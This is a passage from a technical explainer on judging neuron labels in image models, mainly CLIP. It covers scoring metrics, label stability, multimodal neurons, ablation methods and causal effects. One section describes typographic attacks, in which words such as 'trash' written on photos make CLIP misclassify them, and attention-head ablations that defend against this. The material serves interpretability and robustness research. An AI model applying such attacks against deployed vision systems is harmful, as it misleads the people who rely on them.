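| IoU | | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
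| Sensitivity | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Mean of sensitivity and specificity | inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail |
| Accuracy | | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| AUC, firing as truth | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| AUC, concept as truth | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

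Correlation here is Pearson's, which measures how closely the activations and the concept probabilities rise and fall together. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, which Oikarinen and colleagues draw by varying the threshold on the concept probability.

AUC can treat either the neuron's firing or the concept as the truth. With firing as the truth, it is the chance that the label is a better fit for a random image that makes the neuron fire than for one that doesn't. This version tends to miss labels that are too broad. With the concept as the truth, AUC is the chance that a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random other image. This is the usual way to judge a detector, but it tends to miss labels that are too narrow. So does the mean activation difference,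 the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For ideal neurons whose concept appears in at least a tenth of the images, nearly all the scores detect both kinds of damage. As the concept becomes rarer, the drop in the failing scores shrinks towards zero.

Top-and-random sampling fails for a different reason, since ordinary correlation passes. To save money, some researchers score labels on a sample in which half the inputs are the neuron's top-activating examples and half are random. With so many top examples, the correlation behaves much like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels that OpenAI researchers generated for language-model neurons in 2023 had high correlations on such samples but fairly low F1 scores in a later study.

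Real wrong labels aren't random subsets, so the tests could be unrepresentative. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated them on an image classifier with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. The percentages changed, a few of them by a lot, but the same five scores stayed above 90% in both tests.

### How an average hides a narrow label

The appendix to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines inverse balanced accuracy as the average of sensitivity (the share of concept images on which the neuron fires) and specificity (the share of other images on which it does not fire). This average equals (informedness + 1) / 2, so informedness, which Gale and colleagues used to match AlexNet's units with classes, has the same weakness as inverse balanced accuracy.

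Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 images, 1,000 of them showing cats, and a neuron fires on exactly those 1,000. Half the cats are black.

| Label | Images it applies to | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black cat | 500 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.99975 | 0.5 |
| cat | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| small pet | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under the label "black cat", the 500 images of other cats count as false alarms. They are half of the images that make the neuron fire, but only 0.05% of the 999,500 images without a black cat, so specificity barely falls. For an ideal neuron whose concept has base rate *b*, a label that covers only half of the concept's images lowers the average of sensitivity and specificity by *b* / (2(2 − *b*)). That is 0.026 when one image in ten shows the concept and 0.00025 when one in a thousand does.

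For a rare concept, a one-point fall in specificity adds far more errors than a one-point fall in sensitivity, but the average of the two counts both falls equally. So a label also needs a precision figure, or a score such as F1 that includes precision. But precision, F1, IoU and correlation all change with the base rate, so they are hard to compare across datasets with different mixes of images.

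It is less clear how much this matters for choosing labels. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts were known, mostly output neurons, and checked how reliably each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and AUPRC 0.84. F1, IoU and the mean of sensitivity and specificity each averaged 0.81, although that mean had failed the earlier test. Precision alone averaged 0.67. On one image classifier, precision scored 0.999 when the only candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adding units and labels for 400 broader categories lowered its score to 0.08, while F1 scored 0.88.

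Passing the two tests doesn't make a score reliable either. Adding 1 to every activation of a bird classifier's concept neurons doesn't change what they detect, but it lowered cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 on the same scale. (The paper's text and table give different figures but support the same conclusion.) Correlation, which the paper recommends over cosine similarity, didn't change.

### "Text" as the label for a third of CLIP's neurons

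Hoang and colleagues also used GPT-4V to label the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, just before its final pooling step, and compared the labels with MILAN's. MILAN had labelled 168 of the 512 simply "text". For many of these, GPT-4V named a particular word, or text from a particular source such as video games.

If GPT-4V is right, the label "text" is too broad. Suppose one image in ten contains text and a neuron fires only for video-game text, which appears in one image in a thousand. "Text" then has a precision of 100%, so a rater looking at the top images would approve it, but the neuron's sensitivity to text is 1%. Researchers also can't use a label that fits 168 neurons to choose which of them to examine.

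GPT-4V's labels may instead be too narrow. For CLIP, Hoang and colleagues started from the 100 top-activating images and again kept the 36 most alike, partly because GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no common theme. But if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, this filter will tend to keep pictures of one and drop the other, so the label will describe only the first. One CLIP neuron got the label "nfl team merchandise". If it also fired for something unrelated to sport, this procedure could easily hide that.

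### Testing labels on generated images

To check that label, Hoang and colleagues had a language model propose five sibling concepts, such as tennis team merchandise. An image generator then made 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of its siblings. The researchers paired every concept picture with every sibling picture, and in 98.4% of the pairs the concept picture activated the neuron more.

This score is an AUC that treats the concept as the truth. On ordinary collections of images, such a score tends to miss labels that are too narrow. The siblings partly make up for that, because if the neuron responded to sports merchandise in general, the tennis pictures would activate it too and the score would fall towards 50%. The siblings can't reveal that a neuron also responds to an unrelated concept, because their pictures wouldn't show it. They can also be badly chosen. Hoang and colleagues found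 that the language model might offer "rectangles" as a sibling of "lines", although every rectangle contains lines.

Other studies compare generated images of the concept with a dataset of ordinary images, and treat all the ordinary images as lacking the concept. Some of them will contain it, so the concept vector has missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers who do this tend to pick scores that missing labels barely affect, such as the mean activation difference. These scores can't detect an over-narrow label. They suggest measuring sensitivity on generated images and precision on real ones, then combining the two into F1.

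### Raters who make mistakes

Human raters could label every image in the probing dataset, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label, with three raters per image. The paper also reports an error rate of about 13% among crowd workers, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 1,000 images in a million show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 870 of them and wrongly mark about 130,000 others, so any precision or correlation computed from those marks would be nearly useless.

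Choosing images unevenly reduces the cost of human ratings. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates which images fit the label, and raters mostly see images where that estimate, the neuron's activation or both are unusual. Each answer gets a weight that corrects for how likely the image was to be chosen. Top-and-random sampling, as usually practised, lacks this correction. The method reached similar accuracy to random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

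They combine the votes by Bayes' rule to account for rater errors. If a label applies to 1% of images and each rater errs 13% of the time, three unanimous "yes" votes make it only 75% likely that the label applies. Together, the two changes cut the estimated cost of their full study from $108,000 to $720. Across the two vision models in that study, the best labels were weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These labels beat those from recent captioning methods that use large language models, which suggests that a short phrase is often the wrong form for a neuron's label.

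### How far a label depends on the probing images

Even with perfect ratings, a label rests on a finite set of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score on the probing dataset can lie from its true value. For accuracy, the error is at most

*r* = √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of images. For sensitivity, *n* is only the number of images that show the concept, and for precision it is only the number on which the neuron fires. (This paper uses "recall" for sensitivity, the reverse of the same group's usage in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.) When a method picks the best of many candidate labels, δ has to be divided by the number of candidates, because each extra candidate is another chance for a poor label to score well by luck.

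ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. With 1,000 candidate labels and 95% confidence, the formula bounds the error at 0.01 for every accuracy estimate but only at 0.33 for every sensitivity estimate. Getting sensitivity to within 0.05 would take about 2,100 images per concept, or two million images in total if each concept appears in one of every thousand. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors are smaller. But in simulations with a concept that rare, Yan and colleagues also found much larger errors for sensitivity and AUC than for precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors, but it did badly in the missing-labels and extra-labels tests.

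They also measured stability directly. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling images with replacement, reran the labelling method on each, and counted how often each neuron received its most frequent label.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

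In the transformer, the label CLIP-Dissect assigned most often to a neuron appeared in only about half the runs, and it took almost six labels on average to cover 90% of them. A single run can therefore leave out several close alternatives, so Yan and colleagues propose reporting the whole set. Some of these labels may be near-synonyms, which would make the disagreement less important than it looks from the percentages.

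A stable label can still be wrong, since a method that labeled every neuron "text" would give the same result in all 100 runs. Yan and colleagues derive a minimum probability that their set contains the right label, but they assume that the right label is among the candidates and outscores the others by a fixed margin. They also treat the 100 runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same original images.

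Resampling can't show what would happen on a different kind of image. A 2021 study of BERT, a text-only language model, found that neurons seemed to have one clear meaning when judged by their top-activating sentences in one dataset, and a completely different meaning in another. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that looking only at top-activating examples contributed to this, and they recommend checking a label on more than one dataset.

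## Neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words

A label that fits a neuron's responses to one set of images may not fit its responses to another, and the images used to test a multimodal neuron can include photographs, drawings and printed words. An overall sensitivity figure averages over these forms. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of photographs of Spider-Man, 90% of drawings of him and 10% of pictures that show only his printed name. Its sensitivity is 0.90 on a test set of 800 photographs, 150 drawings and 50 printed names, but 0.65 on a set with equal numbers of each. Neither figure shows that the neuron hardly responds to the name, so researchers need to measure sensitivity separately for each form.

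### A test grid for one concept

Specificity also needs several tests, because different kinds of wrong input expose different mistakes. This grid lists images for testing a neuron labelled "Spider-Man":

| | Photographs | Drawings | Printed words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider-Man | people in the costume | comic panels | "Spider-Man" |
| Look-alikes | people in other red and blue costumes | other masked heroes | "spinner", "spice" |
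| Related concepts | spiders, Peter Parker without the mask | Spider-Man's enemies | "spider", "web" |
| Unrelated | kitchens | cartoon ducks | "table", "Tuesday" |

With one threshold for all twelve cells, the top row gives three sensitivities and the other rows give nine false-alarm rates.

A neuron that fires for any writing will also fire for "Spider-Man", so a test needs unrelated words to show that the neuron isn't specific to Spider-Man. Words with similar spellings show whether the neuron responds to letters rather than meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues describe an "-ing" neuron whose activation seems to depend on how many letter changes separate a string from the one that activates it most. They also found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and an angel neuron that responds to "Los Angeles"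 and to California on a map. They suspect that one neuron can respond to two unrelated concepts because the concepts are alike in one form, such as spelling, but they have not ruled out coincidence.

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron also fires for spiders and the word "spider". These responses are false positives if the concept is the superhero alone, but not if it is "spiders and Spider-Man". Goh and colleagues show photographs, drawings and words that activate the neuron, but they don't report how often each kind of input does so.

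A neuron's sensitivity can also depend on which other neurons the model has. CLIP's Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities, but its United States neuron generally doesn't fire for the names of American cities. A more local neuron, such as the one for the West Coast, fires instead. As a detector of "United States", the United States neuron would therefore miss many American cities, even though the model recognises them.

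### The Trump neuron at different activation levels

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mostly a mid-sized ResNet called RN50-x4. They sampled 50 neurons to estimate how many had a recognisable meaning, and classified 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as uninterpretable. Their preliminary analysis of the layer used the photographs and words that activated each neuron most strongly, as well as feature visualisations, which are images generated to produce a high activation.

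The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%. This interval accounts for sampling error in choosing the 50 neurons, but not for mistakes in judging them. The 76% is therefore the share of neurons for which the researchers could find a plausible label, and some of those labels might fail a test of sensitivity or specificity.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" tests a few neurons much more thoroughly. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They divided the Trump neuron's activation range into equal steps and drew a fixed number of images for each step from a collection similar to CLIP's training data. They had to run millions of images through the model to fill the extreme steps. A labeller then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing their activations.

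The researchers measured activations in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its most negative activations came from images of musicians such as Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers searched Google Images for both terms and took the top ten results for each without looking at their activations. Most of these images also produced strong negative activations.

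These negative values are measured before the function that sets negative activations to zero. Later layers receive the same zero for a rainbow flag as for any other image with a negative value, so the pattern is evidence about the neuron's input weights but can't affect the network's output.

Goh and colleagues warn that plots of this kind show precision but not recall (sensitivity). If the neuron fails to fire for some pictures of Trump, those pictures will have activations near zero, among millions of unrelated images. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 images related to Trump, and 3,000 of them have activations near zero, along with eight million other images. A labeller who sees 30 images from that step has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 3,000. The plot will almost certainly show no Trump images near zero, even though the neuron misses 30% of the Trump images in the collection.

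Weighting each step by the number of images in it would not solve the problem. If one of the 30 images related to Trump, the weighted estimate would be about 270,000 Trump-related images near zero, or 27 times as many as the whole collection contains.

Goh and colleagues therefore also started with the concept and measured the activation. They searched for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed any without a clear view of the face, and plotted the median activation for each person. This method can reveal misses, but it covers only clear photographs in one setting, a small part of one cell in the grid. The researchers also acknowledge that image-search results may not be representative.

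### A neuron that changes its meaning with its activation

The researchers also labelled more than 400 images for what they call the East Africa neuron. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other strong national associations. At medium activations, which are far more common, the images seemed mostly about ethnicity. The researchers suggest that any picture of a person gives weak evidence of a region, while a flag gives strong evidence but rarely appears.

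The label therefore depends on the threshold. Someone who used this neuron to find pictures of East Africa might get good results at a high threshold, but at a medium threshold they would mostly be selecting people by ethnicity. The regional part of the label is also doubtful because, according to the plot's caption, this is the neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

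Goh and colleagues checked region neurons with more than one kind of input. Many of these neurons fire for the relevant part of an unlabelled world map. Because other neurons may respond weakly to part of a map by accident, the researchers recommend checking that a neuron fires for the same region on several maps and for the names of places there. They estimate that about 4% of the neurons in RN50-x4 are regional, or up to 8% under a looser definition.

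### Is the concept a person or a topic?

Whether the Trump neuron's response to Mike Pence is a false alarm depends on what the neuron is supposed to represent. Goh and colleagues think of most of these neurons as visual versions of topic features, which language models use to group words that occur in similar contexts. On this view, a person neuron responds to many things associated with the person, and most strongly to the person. Pence is then a weaker instance of the topic, and the neuron's response to him helps CLIP represent him.

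Others describe the same neurons as representing specific concepts, and Choksi and colleagues compare them to the brain's concept cells. Supporters of this view can treat the response to Pence as a weak side effect that a higher threshold removes. This reading fits the finding that precision is over 90% with a threshold of 30 standard deviations.

The topic view seems to describe the Trump neuron better, because later layers also receive the weaker responses that a high threshold would discard. But the evidence for this view is informal. Goh and colleagues found that the activations closely matched their intuition about who is associated with Trump, but they had no independent measure of association. A stronger test would rank people by how often captions mention them alongside Trump, then check whether the neuron's activations for new photographs of them follow the same order.

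Some of CLIP's neurons may not fit either description. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes each MLP neuron it studies in the transformer version of CLIP with the texts whose CLIP vectors best rebuilt the neuron's effect on the output. The texts for neuron 4 in one late layer included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all belong to a winter topic. Those for neuron 2914 mentioned stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts, but also the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, which are hard to explain as an association with limousines. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, which are often unrelated. Goh and colleagues called only 18% of their sample polysemantic, but the two studies used different networks, layers and methods, so their findings don't contradict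 each other.

### Raising a neuron on a blank image

The experiments on the Trump and East Africa neurons concern what makes a neuron fire. Goh and colleagues have much less evidence about what a neuron does to CLIP's output. To work out which neurons matter for a caption, they approximated CLIP's matching score as

score ≈ *x*ᵀ*Wt* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*t*‖)

where *x* holds the activations of the neurons, *t* is the caption's vector and *W* is a fixed matrix. If neuron *i*'s activation rises by δ, the top of the fraction changes by δ times the *i*-th entry of *Wt*. That entry therefore measures how much the neuron counts towards the caption.

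The researchers calculated these entries for sentences such as "I feel bored" and looked for a small set of neurons that would account for each emotion. "Bored" was roughly a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and "surprised" a celebration neuron plus a shock neuron. Because the formula ignores where things are in the image, they checked it by running a blank image through the encoder, raising the activation of the top neuron for each emotion, and confirming that the score for the matching word went up.

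This does test causal effect, but the researchers report only that the score rose, not by how much or whether the scores of unrelated words rose too. They had also chosen each neuron for its high calculated weight, so a rise was expected. The test shows that raising the neuron's activation can push CLIP towards a word. Because it used a blank image, it doesn't show how much CLIP relies on the neuron when processing a real picture of a bored person.

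In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier to sort ImageNet's 1,000 categories using about three CLIP neurons per category. The right category was among its five highest-scoring answers for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The neurons were often broader than the categories they helped to identify. The classifier used one neuron for birds to help identify bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and one for string instruments to help identify violins, cellos and banjos.

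So a few neurons can carry a lot of information about what an image shows. But the researchers added this classifier to CLIP and designed it to use only three neurons per category. CLIP's own caption scores can draw on every neuron in the layer, and this experiment doesn't measure how much each one contributes to those scores.

### "Trash" written on a photograph

If CLIP's neurons respond strongly to written words, a misleading word in a picture should cause mistakes. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing the same text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it made the intended wrong category the top answer, and did not count images that already had that answer. The writing changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels. These are the results for linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image encoder:

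| Written text | Intended wrong answer | Success | How the researchers found the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | by examining neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | by trying category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | by examining neurons |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | by examining neurons |

Writing in a picture can affect CLIP's classification more than the object does. The writing doesn't have to name the target category, since neither "trash" nor "meow" contains any word from its target category's name.

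The researchers chose "trash" after finding a neuron that responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The attack succeeded, but this is only weak evidence that the neuron is involved, because they found "shark" by trying category names, without examining any neurons, and it worked better than two of the three texts they found through neurons.

The larger problem is that writing "trash" on a photograph changes many activations at once. It can affect every neuron that responds to those letters, to the word's meaning or to writing in general, and any of them could cause the mistake. To isolate the waste-container neuron's effect, a researcher could run the photograph with the word on it while holding that neuron at its activation for the clean photograph. If the mistake persisted, other parts of the network would be enough to produce it. The reverse experiment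 would run the clean photograph and set only this neuron to its activation for the photograph with the word on it. Goh and colleagues report neither experiment.

Misleading text still affects newer models. In the SCAM benchmark, cited in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the success rates above, because an attack can lower accuracy without producing the intended wrong answer.

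### Colours and the names of colours

In the Stroop test, people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as "green" in red ink, and have to name the colour of the ink. They make more mistakes and take longer than when the name and ink match. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP had a very high error rate on this task. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, ran the test on CLIP at a much larger scale. On white backgrounds, CLIP chose the written colour for 81% of the images and the colour of the letters for 17%. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the written colour for 60%, the background for 38% and the letters for 2%. Rewording the question made little difference to how often it chose the colour of the letters.

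Arias and colleagues then ran the images with coloured backgrounds, 495,000 in all, through CLIP's convolutional encoder and sorted its neurons by what activated them. Some neurons responded to a colour, some to any word, some to one colour name regardless of the ink colour, and some to one colour whether it appeared as a word, as ink or as a background. They call this last group "color multimodal" neurons and found them in fairly shallow layers, whereas earlier work had found multimodal neurons only in deep layers. Neurons for colour names were more common in deeper layers.

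Separating the word, the ink and the background is what a test of a multimodal neuron requires. But the index behind the sorting uses only the images that activate a neuron most:

*f*꜀ = (sum of activations on top images with colour *c*) / (sum of activations on all top images)

This is precision weighted by activation, so it says nothing about misses.

The test images also limit the index. Arias and colleagues always used three different colours for the word, ink and background so that they would conflict. Each image can therefore count towards "red" in only one of these three ways. A neuron's three scores for red can add up to at most 1, so a perfectly balanced multimodal neuron could score no more than a third on each. A neuron with a clear preference for red ink could easily score higher for ink.

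Neurons in shallow layers also receive input from only a limited area of the image, so some multimodal ones might respond to pieces of letters rather than to a whole colour name. Tests with similarly spelled words would help settle this. Arias and colleagues examined the neurons hoping to explain why CLIP's output matches the written word instead of the ink colour, but they did not change any activations, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

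### Attention heads that carry written words

Since 2025, researchers have traced much of the effect of written words in CLIP's transformer image encoders to particular attention heads rather than neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work independently. Besides the image patches, the encoder has an extra position called the class token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final description of the image.

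In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained linear classifiers to predict both the object in an image and the misleading word written on it from the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each attention head's attention to image patches went to the text. They set each head's contribution to the class token to zero, starting with the heads that attended most to the text, and kept the change if it made the model more resistant to misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images fell by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

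The table gives results for five models. Object accuracy is measured on images with a misleading word, and word reading is the share of pictured words that the model matched to the right entry in a short list.

| Model | Heads ablated | Object accuracy before | Object accuracy after ablation | Object accuracy with the word blurred instead | Word reading, before and after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
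| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5%, 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8%, 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5%, 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1%, 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8%, 54.5% |

Ablating these heads achieved between 67% and 92% of the improvement that came from blurring the word in the picture, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the word's effect passes through them. Some of the effect evidently passes through other parts of the models, and three of the five models could still read more than half of the test words after the ablation.

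Hufe and colleagues also tested a single attention head much as others have tested neurons. They measured the attention from head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B to the image patches and used it to distinguish images with added text from the originals, with an AUC of 0.887. Many of the originals with high values contained watermarks or copyright notices, so some of the apparent false positives were errors in the test labels.

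This is much stronger causal evidence than the attacks of 2021, because the researchers changed the network rather than the image. But it doesn't rule out a role for neurons. Hufe and colleagues considered only attention heads, because attention layers made the word easier for a linear classifier to predict and MLP layers usually made it harder. MLP neurons could still use the word after the heads pass it to the class token, in which case ablating the heads would also cut off those neurons' input.

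Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for separate heads for writing and for objects. They trained a network to break each late head's output into a few active features at a time, and examined which images activated each feature. In some heads, most features responded to visually similar objects, while in others, most responded to images that shared little except similar writing. One feature grouped "Tamron" with "Tabor", which suggests it responds to letter shapes rather than meaning.

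They then stopped the writing heads from passing information from the patches to the class token. Averaged over five models, object accuracy on a set of only 180 images with misleading words rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. On a set of 1,000 such images, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 69.9%. If letters and objects reach the class token mostly through different heads, a neuron that responds to both a spider and the word "spider" probably combines information that earlier parts of the network kept separate, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

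The same group's *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds writing heads by testing random directions in each head's output, without training an extra network. Ablating such heads in the image encoders of several language models improved the models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied the class token after the encoder's last layer. They used a sparse autoencoder to split it into features and estimated how much each feature added to the score of a particular caption. By looking for features that contributed unusually strongly to wrong matches, they found more than 220 failure cases, some of which involved words written in the image. Adding a phrase such as "an image of" to the caption reduced the errors caused by writing.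 Each feature is a direction that combines many values of the class token, so the method can link a mistake to writing but does not show that any single neuron was responsible.

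## Measuring what a neuron does to the model's output

To measure a neuron's causal effect, a researcher runs each input through the network twice, once normally and once with the neuron's activation overwritten. The effect is the difference between the two outputs, averaged over inputs:

effect = average over inputs *x* of [ *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x* | do(*n* = *v*)) ]

Here *y* is the output of interest, such as the score for "dog", and do(*n* = *v*) means that the researcher sets neuron *n* to the value *v* and lets the later parts of the network respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied this notation from the study of causation to a language model in *The Hydra Effect*. They point out that networks are much easier to experiment on than most systems because a researcher has the complete causal graph and can read or change any value in it.

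The average can hide how much the effect varies between images. A neuron that raises the dog score by 0.5 on 2% of images and does nothing on the rest has an average effect of 0.01. A neuron that raises the score on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an average effect of zero.

The measured effect also depends on which output is used. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it misses small effects. Studies of language models therefore often use logits, the raw scores that a final step converts into probabilities, or KL divergence, which measures how much the next-word probabilities have changed from their original values.

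### What to put in the neuron's place

| Method | Value written into the neuron | What it assumes | How it can create an unusual state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-ablation | 0 | Zero is the neuron's resting value | The neuron may never be near zero |
| Mean-ablation | Its average over a dataset | The average says nothing about the concept | The neuron may never take its average value |
| Resampling | Its activation on a random other input | The other input lacks the concept | The value may not fit the other activations |
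| Patching | Its activation on a chosen input | The two inputs differ only in the concept | The value may not fit the other activations |
| Amplification | A multiple of its activation, or a high fixed value | Large values act like ordinary ones, only more so | The value may exceed any the network has met |

*Shannon observables* (2025) gives one definition that covers zero-ablation, mean-ablation and resampling. In all three, the neuron's new value is statistically independent of the original input, so the neuron no longer carries any information about that input. The definition excludes patching from a matched input and scaling the natural activation, because in both cases the new value still depends on the input.

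Mean-ablation can act as weak amplification. If a neuron's activation is 10 on dog images, which make up a tenth of the dataset, and 0 on all others, its average is 1. Replacing the activation with that average removes most of the signal from dog images but adds a small dog signal to every other image. Resampling avoids the artificial value of 1 by using the neuron's activation on another input. But when the neuron is ablated on a dog image, a tenth of the replacements will come from other dog images and leave it unchanged. Resampling is also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement inputs for each ablation.

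An experiment by Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by the measured or estimated effect of zeroing them, then replaced them in several ways. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's margin, which is the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one.

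| Replacement | Fall in margin |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Zero, in 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The selected neurons typically had an activation of about 2.5 in magnitude, which varied by only about 0.1 from question to question. The model relies on this steady signal, which seems to carry no information about which city is the capital. These neurons are real examples of the hypothetical "constant neuron" in the dog classifier. The usual comparison with random neurons did not reveal the problem. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%, so the effect generalises, but it applies to answering this kind of question, not to knowledge of any particular capital.

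A different difficulty with amplification is that the next layer may counteract it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to a language model's running total at each word. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

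This could explain why researchers who steer language models have had to raise some features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction starts to weaken when a layer's contribution exceeds about twice its normal size, so amplifying a feature enough may overwhelm it. They did not test this explanation directly. If it's right, amplifying a feature enough to produce a visible effect also puts the model in states that never occur on real text. The explanation may not apply to CLIP's image encoder, because earlier work cited by Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in vision transformers tended to reinforce each other.

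### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if removing the neuron removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if raising its activation produces the behaviour on an input that would not otherwise cause it. A neuron can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model's dog score equals min(1, *n*₁ + *n*₂), and both neurons are 1 on dog images and 0 on a blank image. On a dog image, removing one neuron leaves the sum at 1, so the score does not change, but removing both lowers it to 0. On the blank image, raising either neuron to 1 raises the score to 1. The table compares this model with one whose score is min(*n*₁, *n*₂), which needs both neurons.

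| Intervention | Score is min(1, *n*₁ + *n*₂) | Score is min(*n*₁, *n*₂) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one neuron on a dog image | no change | falls by 1 |
| Remove both on a dog image | falls by 1 | falls by 1 |
| Raise one neuron on a blank image | rises by 1 | no change |
| Raise both on a blank image | rises by 1 | rises by 1 |

A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time in the first model would conclude that neither neuron matters. If they instead raised each neuron's activation on a blank image, as Goh and colleagues did with CLIP's emotion neurons, they would conclude that each controls the score. Both experiments are sound, but ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron to produce the score, while raising the activation tests whether the neuron can change the score.

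Changing both neurons at once can distinguish the two models. If either neuron is enough, removing both has a larger effect than the two single removals combined (1 against 0), and raising both has a smaller effect than the two single increases combined (1 against 2). If the model needs both neurons, the pattern is reversed.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) seems to interpret this pattern backwards. The study ablated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Removing two features together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper takes this as evidence that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information. But if one feature could fully replace another, removing either alone would have no effect, and the ratio would be above 1. One would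 expect ratios below 1 if the features worked in series, because removing any one of them would break the same process.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a pattern consistent with redundancy in a language model. Ablating one readable unit changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a measure of information), while ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the single ablations would suggest. The paper concludes that when such a unit fires, a feature that the model uses is probably active, but that unit did not necessarily cause the output.

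Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn such a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that the rest of a trained network developed with the neuron present. Silencing the neuron afterwards shows how much that network depends on it, but a network that never had the neuron might have learned another way to do the task.

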